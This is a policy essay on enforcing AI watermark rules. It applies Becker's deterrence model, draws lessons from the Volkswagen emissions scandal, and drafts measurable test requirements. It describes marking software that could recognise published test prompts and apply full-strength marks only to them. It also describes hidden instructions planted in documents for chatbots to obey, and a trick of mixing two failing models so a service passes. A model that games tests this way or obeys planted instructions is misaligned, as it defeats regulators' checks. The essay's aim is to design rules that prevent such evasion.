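A regulator that can seldom prove intent can still ask when a developer would have a financial reason to weaken its mark. The usual method comes from the economist Gary Becker, whose *Crime and Punishment* (1968) treats breaking the law as an ordinary choice, made when the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and money would bring elsewhere. On this account, offenders have much the same motives as everybody else but face different benefits and costs. Becker meant the analysis to cover tax evasion and other white-collar offences as well as robbery, so it applies fairly easily to companies.

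### The condition and its terms

Suppose an offence brings in an income of Y, and the authorities convict the offender with probability p and impose a penalty f. The offender's expected utility is pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y), where U measures how much the offender values a given income. A company that cares only about its average profit values every euro equally, so the expression reduces to Y − pf. Once the other costs of the offence are included, weakening a mark pays when

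G > p × F + L

G is the extra profit the developer makes by weakening the mark. It includes profit from customers who would otherwise have left and savings from using less computation and receiving fewer complaints. If the developer keeps €100 million of sales at a 50% margin, those sales add €50 million to G.

The probability that weakening the mark leads to a fine, p, is much lower than the chance that somebody notices the weakening. Somebody has to test the mark, the test has to reveal the shortfall, and the authority has to prove a breach that stands up on appeal. If the chances of these steps are 50%, 60% and 50%, p is 15%.

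F is the fine the authority imposes, which may be far below the legal maximum. L is the expected value of everything else the developer loses, such as legal fees, the cost of repairing the mark and customers who leave after a scandal. A signatory of the EU's Code of Practice that is caught cheating may also lose the "greater predictability" and reduced paperwork that the European Commission offers signatories.

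### A company with a turnover of €10 billion

Suppose a developer with a turnover of €10 billion would gain €50 million by weakening its mark. Its maximum fine under the AI Act is €300 million. Leaving other losses aside for now, weakening the mark loses money on average if the chance of that fine is above one in six (50/300). At the 15% chance worked out above, the expected fine is €45 million, so weakening still pays.

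| Chance of a fine | Fine needed to cancel a €50 million gain | Within the €300 million maximum? |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | €1 billion | No |
| 10% | €500 million | No |
| One in six | €300 million | Just |
| 25% | €200 million | Yes |
| 50% | €100 million | Yes |
| 100% | €50 million | Yes |

If the authority would impose a fine of only €30 million, weakening the mark would be profitable even if the developer were certain to be caught, because it would still keep €20 million. A fine that size is plausible, since an authority may count a signatory's commitments in its favour and may hesitate to impose the maximum for a faint watermark.

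Other losses can change whether weakening the mark pays. If weakening it would also cost the company an expected €20 million in lost contracts and legal fees, the threshold at the maximum fine falls from one in six to one in ten.

The one-in-six threshold doesn't depend on the company's size. It applies to any company that faces the 3% maximum fine and would gain 0.5% of turnover, as in the example. If the gain exceeds 3% of turnover, even the certainty of a maximum fine cannot deter the company, and only the other losses can.

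The gain and the probability of discovery also have to cover the same period. If the €50 million is a yearly gain and the authority is certain to discover the weakening, but only after seven years, the company will have made €350 million by then. The speed of discovery therefore matters as well as its probability.

If a company cares only about average profit, only the product of p and F affects its decision, so a regulator could halve its testing and double its fines with the same effect. Becker noted that this tempts governments, because catching offenders costs public money and raising a fine costs almost nothing. He used this to explain why punishments in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries were severe and the chances of capture were low. The AI Act sets a maximum fine, which rules out much of this saving. Once the fine reaches the maximum, the regulator can strengthen the deterrent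 only by raising the chance of catching the company, which means paying for more tests.

Companies may not be indifferent to risk. Becker showed that if offenders dislike risk, a given percentage increase in the penalty deters them more than the same increase in the probability of punishment, and that the reverse holds if they like risk. The American crime statistics he had suggested that probability mattered more, but they covered felonies such as burglary and car theft. A chief executive who would lose the job over a €300 million fine may well be more cautious than the formula implies, while an investor with shares in a hundred companies would probably accept the risk.

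### How California counts violations

In California, a single continuing breach, penalised at $5,000 a day, would come to about $1.8 million a year. A gain of €50 million a year is about €137,000 a day, so the company would earn back each day's penalty in less than an hour. The law doesn't cover text, so the comparison applies to a developer that leaves the hidden disclosure out of its images, video or audio.

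How much the law deters depends on what a court counts as a violation. If a court counted each broken requirement once a day, a company that neither embeds the hidden disclosure nor offers a detection tool would owe about $3.65 million a year. If it counted every image without the disclosure, the penalty would reach $50 million after 10,000 images, which a popular generator could produce very quickly. The rule that each day is a separate violation fits the daily count best, because it would add little if every image already counted. A company's lawyers will probably plan for the daily count, though the uncertainty may deter a cautious company.

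### How many users a mark drives away

The €50 million gain is an assumption, and the best-known evidence on the real figure comes from OpenAI. According to a *Wall Street Journal* account of the company's internal documents, quoted in Willison (2024), nearly 30% of the ChatGPT users OpenAI surveyed in April 2023 said they would use ChatGPT less if OpenAI deployed watermarks and a rival didn't. About 69% believed that technology for detecting cheating would lead to false accusations. By August 2024, according to The Decoder (2024), OpenAI had had a detector ready for about a year but had not released it.

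The result depends heavily on what those users would really do. As a rough calculation, suppose they account for 30% of the example company's revenue and cut their spending by 10%. Revenue falls by €300 million, and at a 50% margin the company loses €150 million in profit. Even at the maximum fine, the chance of being fined would have to be one in two to deter weakening. If they cut their spending by only 1%, the loss is €15 million and a chance of one in twenty is enough.

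People often tell surveys that they will leave a service and then stay. Anthropic's announcement in August 2026 that it would watermark Claude's text worldwide was closer to a real test. Much of the reaction was hostile. The commentary site Daring Fireball's *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026) complained that the original announcement did not describe how the mark worked. The site had first guessed that it used hidden characters. Subscription Insider's *Claude Users Cancel Paid Subscriptions Over New AI Watermark* (2026) relays Business Insider's finding that dozens of people had posted on X that they had cancelled. Business Insider interviewed four of them.

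One Claude user, Arturo Villarroya, who works in public policy, cancelled a subscription of at least $100 a month. 凤凰网's *Anthropic水印计划引发争议 Claude用户取消订阅、考虑中国模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the same reporting, adds that he feared the mark would remain on original writing that Claude had only translated, spell-checked or lightly summarised, and that this would cause trouble in workplaces and universities with strict rules on AI. He was moving to Cursor and Grok.

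Anthropic told Business Insider that it had seen no overall rise in cancellations. Losing a hundred subscribers at $100 a month would cost it $120,000 a year, and it would have to lose more than 40,000 of them to lose €50 million in sales. The cancellation figures cover only the first few days, though, and don't show how large business customers will react, who tend to change suppliers when a contract ends. Anthropic later marked its older models as well, which it would have been less eager to do if the reaction had hurt it badly.

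Users don't seem to notice the watermark itself. Anthropic cites a test in which Google DeepMind gave some Gemini users watermarked answers and found no statistically significant difference in their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The complaints in August were driven by the announcement and the fear that a client or an employer might one day check.

Users can't tell a strong watermark from a faint one, which limits what a developer can gain by weakening its mark in secret. A user who leaves because Claude has a watermark will leave either way. To win that user back, the developer would have to let people know that its mark rarely works, and a regulator could hear of this as easily as a customer could. The survey and the cancellations therefore measure what a developer would gain by openly not marking. The gain from secretly weakening the mark is probably much smaller, consisting mainly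 of more varied answers, less computation and fewer customers whose clients later catch them using AI. A developer could still tell a few large customers in private that its mark is weak, or students might discover by experience that one chatbot's essays never get flagged.

### When every rival has to mark

OpenAI's survey asked about a situation in which ChatGPT had a watermark and a rival didn't. The Independent's *OpenAI has built a system that can identify text made by ChatGPT* left out that condition when it reported the 30% figure. The condition matters a great deal because a user who dislikes watermarks has fewer alternatives if every chatbot marks its text.

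Suppose that €40 million of the €50 million gain comes from keeping users who would otherwise switch to an unmarked rival, and €10 million from computation and quality. A rule that binds all rivals removes most of the €40 million. If only €10 million is left to gain, the maximum fine deters with a one-in-30 chance of being imposed, and the €30 million fine with a one-in-three chance. In this example, the rule deters as much as a fivefold increase in fines would, provided it does bind all rivals.

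The EU has made partial progress. CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* names ten of the companies that signed the Code's section for developers, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Grok's developer is not one of the ten, but Article 50(2) binds it in the EU whether or not it signed.

Outside the EU, competition is still uneven. The United Nations University notes that the Act does not require Anthropic to mark an answer for a user in Singapore or São Paulo. Anthropic says it marks these answers anyway because it does not yet have a durable way to limit the mark by region. OpenAI leaves ChatGPT's text unmarked by default outside the EU, so a user in Singapore who dislikes watermarks can switch to ChatGPT. This gives Anthropic a commercial reason to limit its marking to the EU as soon as it can, which would be lawful as long as the text covered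 by the Act still carried the mark. Rules on commercial services also won't stop anyone with a suitable computer from running an open model without a watermark.

### The case for marks that serve developers and users

In *Position*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue that regulation alone will not spread watermarking, because the companies that pay for it get little in return. A developer that marks its text to prevent misuse serves the public but risks losing customers. Governments can try to correct this, but their laws apply only within their borders, regulated developers face competition from unregulated regions, and open models are easy to get. The paper also lists practical barriers. A public detector makes attacks easier, while a restricted one raises questions of fairness. Paraphrasing can defeat any current mark, and the label "AI-generated" ignores the work people put into prompts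 and edits.

Liu and colleagues therefore recommend uses in which the mark helps whoever has to pay for it. A developer that collects training text from the web can use its own watermark to filter out what its models wrote, since training on synthetic text can make a model worse. It can also use the watermark to detect a rival training on its output without permission, because a model trained on marked text tends to pick up the pattern. Users can sometimes benefit too. For example, a university that buys summaries of restricted documents could have each one marked with a key that only the university holds, which would help it trace leaks.

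These private uses would give a developer a reason to make its mark work, but perhaps not as well as the law requires. According to Liu and colleagues, a filter for training data can tolerate a fragile mark, because text that people have edited is more useful for training anyway. The EU's Code, however, requires marks to survive paraphrase. A watermark could therefore serve the developer's purposes and still fail the people the law was meant to help. But a developer that filters its training data this way must have measured how much of its own text the filter catches, and a regulator could ask for those figures.

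In-context watermarking, the paper's main example, doesn't use the developer's key. A conference organiser hides an instruction in a submission sent to reviewers, telling any chatbot that reads it to write in a way that leaves a recognisable pattern. If a dishonest reviewer pastes the submission into a chatbot, the organiser can look for that pattern in the review. The organiser designs the mark, checks for it and benefits from it, so nobody has to trust the developer's tests. But the method relies on models following hidden instructions in documents, and developers have good security reasons to train their models to ignore them.

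Events since 2025 have partly contradicted the paper. When Liu and colleagues wrote it, only Google had deployed a text watermark, in its Gemini app and website. Scott Aaronson had proposed one to OpenAI, which did not adopt it. Anthropic and OpenAI now both mark text and give the EU AI Act as the reason, so a mandate spread watermarking where the developers' own interests had not. It is much less clear that the mandate has produced good watermarks, and here the paper's argument still looks right. A fine can make a developer add a mark, but a developer with no use for the mark has little reason to improve it beyond what an inspector will check.

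### Honest users and privacy

Some critics think governments should not require marks. Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026), argues that lawmakers were worried about deepfakes, that these have mostly failed to cause the predicted harm, and that the burden now falls on people who use AI properly. A watermark shows only whether somebody used AI, not how they used it. Masnick expects people who are hostile to any use of AI to treat a positive result as proof of cheating. He is especially concerned about the effect on people who don't write in their first language and on some disabled people.

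The size of the burden depends on what the person asked the AI to do. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* warns that a press officer who has Claude tidy a human-written press release could give it an AI signature, though light corrections often leave too little to detect. Anthropic says that Claude chooses every word of a translation, so somebody who writes a report in Portuguese and has Claude translate it into English will submit fully marked text, even though every idea in it is their own. This supports the concern about non-native speakers better than the press release example does.

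Users disagree about how much sympathy the objection to watermarks deserves. Monash Lens' *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency* quotes one Reddit comment that "the only reason you wouldn't want [watermarks] is to lie to people", and another from a user who had supplied the instructions and countless refinements and saw Claude as just the tool.

The privacy objection concerns provenance metadata more than watermarks. Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (2026) draws on a WITNESS report about a documentary filmmaker whose editing software uses C2PA. She entered her name and email address when she installed the software, and by default it attaches her account details to every file she exports. When she anonymously sends a press freedom organisation abroad her footage of a confrontation between managers and workers, the file includes her name.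 WITNESS also fears that a government could require creators to attach their identity before they publish, which the C2PA standard would allow without any change.

WITNESS nevertheless generally supports transparency rules, and its example shows a bad default setting more than a flaw in marking itself. The marks that Anthropic adds to text and files contain nothing about the user. Article 50(2) requires output to be detectable as artificial but does not require the mark to show who requested it. A law expressly barring marks that identify the user would answer much of the objection, and developers could no longer use privacy as an excuse for a weak mark.

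The Commission has answered the complaint about honest users mostly by limiting the duties. Standard editing is exempt. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, the separate duty to tell readers that a text is AI-generated generally covers only published text that informs the public on matters of public interest, and it does not apply when a person has genuinely reviewed the text and somebody takes legal responsibility for publishing it. A student or a translator therefore has no duty under the Act to disclose anything. The option to restrict text detectors to experts also helps protect honest users.

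This is a reasonable answer as far as the Act goes, but an employer or a university can set stricter rules, and the experts with access to a detector may include people who advise them. Restricting the detector also weakens deterrence. Fewer people can accuse an honest writer, but fewer can notice a faint mark, so p falls. A regulator could instead protect honest users equally well by requiring a low false positive rate and results worded as "Claude processed this text" rather than "AI wrote this".

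If Masnick is right that deepfakes do little harm, Becker's framework also implies less enforcement. Becker looked for the level of enforcement and punishment that minimises the combined cost of the harm, catching offenders and punishing them, even if some offences continue. Expensive watermark tests are worth paying for only if weak watermarks would leave people noticeably worse off.

### Why honest developers spend too little as well

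A developer that has no plan to profit from weakening its mark may still end up with a poor mark, because nobody rewards it for making a good one.

In May, the European Commission (2026) published a study that assessed text-marking techniques partly on accessibility, meaning how easily stakeholders can verify a technique and correctly interpret its responses. Text watermarks do badly on this for anyone without the key. Suppose one developer's watermark catches 95% of 400-word articles and another's, turned down as in the earlier example, catches 36%. Both developers can say they mark their text and comply with the law. A newspaper choosing between them can't tell which watermark is stronger, so it won't pay more for the better one. If the stronger watermark costs an extra €5 million a year in testing, tuning for each language and computation, its developer is €5 million a year worse off.

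Publishing honest figures can bring a developer bad press. OpenAI reported how its detector performs on short and edited texts, and Rijo put the worst result, the fall to 17%, in the headline. Anthropic published no detection rates and got no such headline. A developer that saw this would learn to publish less, unless every competitor had to publish the same figures.

Better information would solve only part of the problem, because the people who benefit from a strong mark, such as teachers and newspaper readers, are mostly not the developer's customers. In OpenAI's surveys, people worldwide supported an AI detection tool by four to one, while nearly a third of ChatGPT's own users said a watermark might put them off. Some customers would still prefer a strong mark if they could recognise one, for example companies that build products on another developer's model and have their own duty under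 Article 50(2).

A careful developer's extra effort also achieves little while others are careless. Suppose five developers' models each write a fifth of all AI text. Four developers have watermarks that catch 95% of their own models' text, and the fifth has one that catches 20%, so 20% of all AI text goes undetected. If one of the four spends heavily to reach 99%, the undetected share falls only to 19.2%. If the fifth matched the others, it would fall to 5%. The careful developers therefore have reason to wait for the careless one, which has no reason of its own to improve.

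The deterrence condition doesn't help here, because a developer that spends too little on its mark may not be breaking any rule that an authority can enforce. The standard for a mark under Article 50(2) is the generally acknowledged state of the art, which depends partly on what the leading companies do. If they all spend too little, that standard stays low, and an authority that compares their marks will find none below it.

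## Writing a requirement that can be tested

Article 50(2) judges a mark against the state of the art, and the Code of Practice calls for low error rates without giving a figure. A regulator who wants a rule that a developer can clearly fail has to specify the measurement, the content to be tested, the ordinary alterations made before testing, the allowed false positive rate, the passing score, and who may change the test later. Car regulators have made similar choices about exhaust emissions and fuel use for decades, and their record shows fairly well where such rules go wrong.

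### How Volkswagen's software recognised the test

Before a new car goes on sale, a laboratory puts it on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that let the wheels turn while the car stands still. A driver follows a published speed profile while instruments measure the exhaust. The American city profile lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 11.04 miles at an average of 21.2 miles per hour. Contag, Li and colleagues point out in *How They Did It* that regulators publish and standardise these conditions so that any independent laboratory can repeat the test fairly. Because the conditions are published, a manufacturer also knows what the car's sensors will register during a test.

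Volkswagen's engine software checked the time and distance travelled against a standard test. According to Scientific American, it also used steering wheel position, speed and air pressure. A steering wheel that stays straight for half an hour is a good sign that the car is on rollers. While the readings matched a test, the engine ran with its full emission controls. On the road the software cut them back, and some cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* puts the number of cars in the United States with such software at about 590,000.

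Volkswagen had a practical reason to cut back the controls. Sending exhaust gas back through the engine lowers nitrogen oxides but produces more soot, which wears out the soot filter. Contag and colleagues cite a complaint by New York's attorney general that the filter would last only 50,000 miles in normal use, although Volkswagen had to make it last 120,000.

The laboratory test never caught Volkswagen's defeat device. In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, hired engineers at West Virginia University to drive three diesel cars around California with portable measuring equipment. The ICCT expected to show that American diesels were clean. On the road, one Volkswagen exceeded the nitrogen oxide limit by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by a factor of 5 to 20, although both passed in the state's own laboratory. A BMW mostly stayed within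 the limit on the road, so the limit was achievable. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a software update, but California's regulator tested again and still found high emissions. The company admitted using the device in September 2015.

Contag and colleagues later examined 926 versions of the software for one Bosch engine computer and found a potential defeat device in 406 of them. They also found strong evidence that Bosch had written the code and that Volkswagen and Fiat had switched it on by setting certain values. A vendor that supplies developers with adjustable watermarking software would be in a similar position to Bosch.

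A published list of test prompts would be the AI equivalent of the speed profile. Marking software could compare each incoming prompt with the list and apply the full-strength watermark to any that match, without knowing who sent them. Kirill Levchenko, one of the researchers who analyzed the Volkswagen software, said that "dynamometer testing is just not enough anymore" in UC San Diego's *Researchers Find Computer Code that Volkswagen Used to Cheat Emissions Tests*.

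### What carmakers could do within the rules

Most of the gap between laboratory and road results arose without secret software. The ICCT compared official fuel figures for new European cars with drivers' fuel logs and company fleet records. Cars used about 9% more fuel on the road than in the official test in 2001, and about 42% more in 2015. Driving habits had not changed that much, so most of the growth came from the way manufacturers prepared for the test. The rules let them start with a fully charged battery, test in a laboratory at nearly 30°C and choose favourable tyres. They could also declare a figure up to 4% below the one they had measured, because the procedure allowed that much for measurement error.

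Exemptions had a similar effect on limits for nitrogen oxides. According to ICCT's *Catching defeat devices* (2019), a change that raises emissions in normal use doesn't count as a defeat device if the engine needs it for a cold start, for safety or to prevent damage. After the Volkswagen scandal, the British, German and French governments tested almost 150 diesel models on the road. About 90% exceeded the limit they had met in the laboratory, and on average they emitted more than six times as much as the standard allowed. According to the University of Michigan, the manufacturers openly claimed that their devices were exempt. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice rejected one such claim, about software that kept the emission controls fully on only between 15 and 33°C. The judges held that software can't be justified as protection for the engine if it would cut the controls back for most of the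 year in normal driving.

From September 2017, the EU replaced the old fuel cycle with a longer and faster one and added a road test for pollutants, in which a car carries portable equipment through town, country and motorway traffic. The law fixes the boundaries of the trip, such as temperature, altitude and the share of motorway driving, but not the route or the exact speeds, so the software has no profile to recognise. New diesel models now emit far less nitrogen oxide in ordinary driving than those of 2015. The road limit was 2.1 times the laboratory limit at first and later fell to 1.43 times. It still doesn't cover driving outside the boundaries. The official fuel figure still comes from the laboratory. The better laboratory test narrowed the gap between that figure and actual use but didn't close it, as the European Commission found that petrol and diesel cars registered in 2021 used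 around 20% more fuel than stated.

The equivalent of a road test for a watermark is to check it on text generated through an ordinary account, from prompts the developer hasn't seen, within published limits on length, language and subject.

### A ban on treating testers differently

EU ecodesign rules set minimum efficiency standards for household products. Since 2019, the rules for refrigerators, televisions and several other products have forbidden manufacturers to sell a product that can detect a test, for example by recognising the test cycle, and automatically change its performance to get a better result. The EU's energy-label law has a similar ban. Both bans apply to the product's design, so an inspector who finds the code that recognises a test has the most important evidence.

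Two further ecodesign rules would suit watermarks well. The first bars software updates that worsen a product's energy use, measured by the original test, unless the owner agrees beforehand. The second concerns test tolerances. An authority's test of a refrigerator may give a slightly different result from the manufacturer's, so the law allows a margin before the authority declares a breach. A manufacturer may not use that margin to declare a better figure than it measured, as carmakers could with their 4% allowance.

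A clause for marks could read: "A developer shall not vary the strength or coverage of a mark, or the threshold of its detector, according to whether a request, prompt or account appears to come from a person testing the mark." The clause includes "prompt" because a developer could otherwise recognize prompts from a published test list and mark the responses to them differently.

The clause also has to allow for legitimate differences between accounts. A developer may test a new watermark on 5% of its users, or let business customers choose whether to turn the mark on. If the clause allowed any difference with a technical justification, developers would find justifications as readily as carmakers did. A better model is American emissions law, which requires manufacturers applying for certification to list the devices that change how their emission controls work. Volkswagen left its own off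 the list. A developer could likewise be allowed to vary its marks for reasons it has written down and sent to the authority beforehand. Any unlisted difference would be a breach, whatever the motive.

### What to measure, and on which content

Under the European Commission's Code, a signatory meets the quality requirements "holistically across all marking techniques employed", not for each technique separately. That is reasonable when the recipient has an untouched file, but it can hide a useless watermark. If a developer tests images with their metadata intact, the signed note in the metadata will by itself bring the detection rate close to 100%. The test should therefore strip the metadata and measure only the watermark.

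For text, the tester should also set the threshold itself, which it can do by running human-written passages through a detector that returns a score. These passages should predate chatbots and match the marked ones in length, language and subject.

The requirement needs to fix the length of the test passages, because even a weak mark can be detected reliably in long ones. In the earlier example, where the mark favours a secret half of the vocabulary, cutting that bias by a quarter lowered the detection rate on 400-word passages from 95% to 75%. On 800-word passages the weakened mark would be detected 97% of the time, so a developer that chose the longer passages could weaken its mark and still report a higher rate than a rival that tested the full-strength mark on 400 words.

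The Code requires tests on content of varied length and subject, and the test data should, as far as possible, not have been used to develop the system. It doesn't list subjects or languages. Testing five subjects, such as news, letters, reviews, essays and encyclopaedia entries, in each of the EU's 24 official languages would require 120 combinations. Generating the marked text would cost a developer almost nothing. Collecting matching human-written passages in Maltese would take more work, but the regulator could do that once and use the collection for every developer.

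### Which alterations the mark should survive

*Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday, 2025) describes a test of the open-source version of SynthID-Text on an open Google model. The model completed five writing tasks, such as a product review and an explanation of quantum computing. GPT-4o then wrote a paraphrase and a separate two- or three-sentence summary of each answer. The detector found the watermark in four of the five original answers and in none of the ten altered versions.

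The experiment is much too small to give a detection rate. If a mark survived such changes a quarter of the time, all ten tries would still fail in about one experiment in 18, and the ten versions came from only five texts. Detecting four of the five originals is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from about 30% to over 99%. The experiment used a fixed threshold and tested no human writing, so the false positive rate at that threshold is unknown. The summaries are also an odd test of the mark, since GPT-4o chose nearly all the words and the Code exempts texts that short. The experiment does show that an ordinary request to a second chatbot can be enough to remove the mark.

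Nemecek and colleagues argue for a shared benchmark. They point out that neither the EU's law nor California's defines robustness in numbers, so a company can adopt a weak marking scheme and still claim to follow the law. They want a common library that applies the same alterations to every developer's output, scores the results automatically and logs them in a public registry. A consortium would maintain the library and add new attacks, while the US standards agency NIST would handle certification. A developer worried about trade secrets could offer a detection interface instead of its full system.

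Their draft scorecard runs from 0 to 5 but defines only the top score for each item. A text detector gets a 5 if it wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of human texts and misses fewer than 1% of marked ones. In the simple scheme above, a full-strength watermark would need passages of about 720 words to meet both limits, so the benchmark would mean little without a stated length. The researchers accept that their plan would burden small firms and open-source projects, and that open copies of a model could bypass it.

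The European Commission's *Three studies on technical solutions to mark and detect AI-generated content* (2026) cover text, images and video, and audio. They give a better idea of what a regulator can measure now. In the text study, Puccetti (2026), in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, ran six published watermarks on two open models with free software. These are the results for the larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, at 1% false positives:

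| Watermark | 200 tokens, unedited | 50 tokens, unedited | Half the words replaced with synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram | 99% | 93% | 89.5% |
| KGW | 100% | 96% | 86% |
| EWD | 99% | 96% | 76.5% |
| SWEET | 99% | 88% | 59.5% |
| SIR | 98% | 83% | 58.5% |
| XSIR | 96% | 84% | 48% |

The six perform almost identically on unedited 200-token passages, but after heavy editing the best scores 41 points higher than the worst. A requirement to test only unedited output would not reveal this difference.

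The figures come from small models continuing ordinary web text with the software's default settings, and Puccetti offers them to illustrate how to score a mark. They look far better than OpenAI's 17% after a quarter of the words were changed. One likely reason is that all six methods push the model towards certain words, while textGrain keeps the model's word choices unchanged on average. A regulator that set its passing score from this table alone might force developers to accept a greater effect on their text.

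A mark that survives more edits isn't always better. Puccetti notes that a robust mark makes forgery easier, because someone can turn a harmless text into a vicious one by changing a few words, and the mark will still identify the developer as its source. This is a good reason to require that a mark survive light editing, but to set the limit well short of replacing half the words, when the text is arguably somebody else's.

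For images, Fritz (2026), in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Image and Video Content*, recommends measuring detection again after each of several common changes: JPEG compression at quality 75 and 50, blurring, resizing and an "80% central crop". A clause would have to specify whether the crop keeps or removes 80% of the picture. Fritz also recommends reporting the AUC, a single score that averages a detector's performance over every possible threshold. The AUC is useful for comparing methods in research but poor for enforcement, because a detector with a high average can still miss a lot at the one threshold its users get. Fritz finds no unified benchmark in the literature and little experience of marks in real deployment, and doubts that any mark can fully resist an attacker who has another AI system redraw the picture.

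### The false positive rate and the pass mark

Research papers mostly measure detection at a 1% false positive rate. Puccetti reports that participants in a technical workshop suggested a lower rate, and that a provider with a lot of traffic might want to wrongly flag fewer than one human text in a million. The full-strength mark that is detected in 95% of 400-word texts at a 1% false positive rate would be detected in 82% at 0.1% and about 22% at one in a million.

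If the law required 95% detection at whatever threshold a developer uses, it would penalize the developers who are most careful to avoid accusing honest writers. To judge the mark, the tester should instead set the threshold at 1% false positives for every developer. To inform users, each developer should publish the threshold it uses, with its false positive and false negative rates at that threshold. Publishing both rates would also fill the gap in the Code's glossary, which ties the error rate to false positives.

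A pass mark of 95% on 400 words of ordinary prose looks demanding but attainable. All six of Puccetti's methods exceeded it on shorter passages. OpenAI reports about 95% on 400 tokens (roughly 300 words) of psychology text, and Mistral reports 91–95% on still shorter passages at a stricter 0.1%. Mathematical text would fail, so technical subjects need a lower pass mark, supported by published measurements.

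The regulator then has to decide how to combine the results from different languages and subjects. An average lets a developer neglect some of them. With ten languages counted equally, a detector that was perfect in nine and caught half the text in the tenth would average 95%. Setting a minimum for every language would address this, but Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) show in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* that such minimums also have a weakness.

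Suppose the rule requires a score of at least 85% in both English and Estonian. A developer has two versions of its model. One scores 99% in English and 79% in Estonian, and the other scores 79% in English and 99% in Estonian. Each version fails, but if the developer sends each request to one of them at random with equal probability, the service scores 89% in both languages and passes. Random selection would not help if the rule instead required an average of at least 90% across the two languages, because each version averages 89% and so does any mixture of them.

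Singh and colleagues prove a general version of this. They imagine a regulator that sees only a product's test results and sells licences whose value depends on those results. A developer with a bad product expects to lose its entry fee, so it stays away. The scheme can keep out every developer that should fail and admit every one that should pass only if any random mixture of failing results also fails and a technical condition on borderline cases holds. Requirements on average scores meet the mixture condition. Requirements on the score of the worst-served group often don't, and neither do checklists on which a product must pass every item.

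In a simulation of the trick, the regulator banned three patterns of results, and the developer mixed them equally. A regulator that compared the mixture with each banned pattern in turn granted the licence, while one that compared it with every possible mixture of the three did not. But if a regulator bans all mixtures, some developers with a good product will also lose their licence because their results look like a mixture.

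How much harm the mixing would do in the language example is debatable, since the public really would get 89% in both languages. The bigger worry is that the developer passes without improving either version and can retire one of them the following week. No regulator sells licences of this kind, and the theorem assumes that the regulator can see only results. A marking law can go further and require each model and marking setting to be tested separately. Developers that route requests between models would have to record which model answered each test prompt. A minimum for each language is then reasonably safe, but a regulator without access to the records should rely on averages.

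### Who may change the test

A required detection rate lets developers choose their method. Critics argue that fixed numbers lock in current technology, but that objection applies to a law that prescribes a particular watermark. In principle, a developer could meet the required rate by keeping a searchable log of its output. Puccetti rates logs as harder than watermarks to defeat by editing, but he warns that they conflict with users' right to have their data deleted, and the Code doesn't accept logs alone. The numbers can still become outdated, so somebody needs the power to change them.

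A dispute over European car emissions shows how awkward that power can be. The Commission set the lenient road limit of 2.1 through a committee of national officials, without going back to the legislature. Paris, Brussels and Madrid sued, and in 2018 the EU's General Court held that the Commission had no authority to relax the limit. The Court of Justice overturned that judgment in 2022 because the cities had no standing to sue, so it did not settle whether the Commission had the authority.

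The AI Office is the natural choice to set the figure for marks in the EU. Measure 4.2 of the Code already provides for the AI Office to endorse test methods after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states, and a task force that includes signatories. The European Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to show compliance, so a figure adopted this way would carry weight without a new law. Developers would help write the test, which is hard to avoid because they know the marks best, but they should not have a veto. The AI Office should publish its reasons whenever it lowers a figure.

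A more serious objection is that developers will optimise only for the test. The fuel figures show that this happens, and that it happened most where the test was fixed and unlike real driving. Using new prompts for each test, drawn from published categories and released afterwards, would keep the test fair without giving developers a known list of prompts to target. It would also help to publish each developer's actual rate as well as whether the developer passed. Refrigerators are regulated in a similar way, with an ecodesign minimum that removes the worst from sale and an energy label that lets buyers see which of the rest are better.

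Raising the minimum regularly would deal with the case where every developer spends too little. Japan's Top Runner programme bases future efficiency targets on the best product already on sale. A similar rule for marks would give the leading developer a reason to hide how well it can do, so the AI Office might base the minimum on the second- or third-best result instead.

### A sample requirement

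A clause built on these choices might look like this:

1. For each model and marking setting that a developer uses to comply, the detector shall recognise on average at least 95% of unedited 400-word passages, counting each listed language and subject equally, and at least 85% in each of them.
2. The tester shall set the threshold so that the detector flags 1% of comparable human-written passages. The developer shall publish the threshold it uses in service and both error rates at that threshold.
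3. After software replaces 10% of the words with synonyms, the detector shall recognise on average at least 75% of the passages. The developer shall also publish the rates after 25% replacement and after translation into another language and back.
4. For images without metadata, the detector shall recognise at least 95%, at 1% false positives, after each of these changes: JPEG compression at quality 50, reduction to half the width and height, and a crop that keeps the central 80% of the area.
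5. A developer shall not vary a mark or detector according to whether a request, prompt or account appears to come from a person testing the mark. It shall notify the authority of any other variation before introducing it.
6. The authority may allow a margin for error in its own tests. A developer shall not rely on that margin.
7. The developer shall repeat the tests before changing a model, key, mark or detector. The detector shall continue to recognise content marked before the change.
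8. The AI Office shall review the figures at least every two years and give twelve months' notice before raising them. Each test shall use new prompts, which the tester publishes afterwards.

The 75% in paragraph 3 comes from OpenAI's results. The detection rate for its watermark fell from 92% to 66% when 10% of the words in a 400-token text were changed. If the signal grows with length as in the simple scheme, and the false positive rate was 1%, the rates for a 400-word text would be about 98% and 80%. OpenAI's watermark would then pass, at least in English prose, while a watermark three-quarters as strong would detect only about half of the edited passages.

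The image figures are less certain. Fritz recommends the alterations but gives no detection rates for commercial marks, so the AI Office should run the test on several generators before it makes the 95% figure binding. Paragraph 7 partly repeats the Code, which already lets a developer retire a detector only if the replacement works at least as well and still reads older marks.

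## Choosing who certifies and who pays the auditor

The sample requirement includes a tester but doesn't specify who it should be. A developer could test its own mark and declare that it passes, a private body could test and certify it, or the regulator could do both. The EU currently relies mostly on the developer, since the AI Act requires no certificate for marks. Other industries have tried all three arrangements, and their experience suggests that who picks and pays the tester matters at least as much as whether the tester is an outsider.

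### What each arrangement offers

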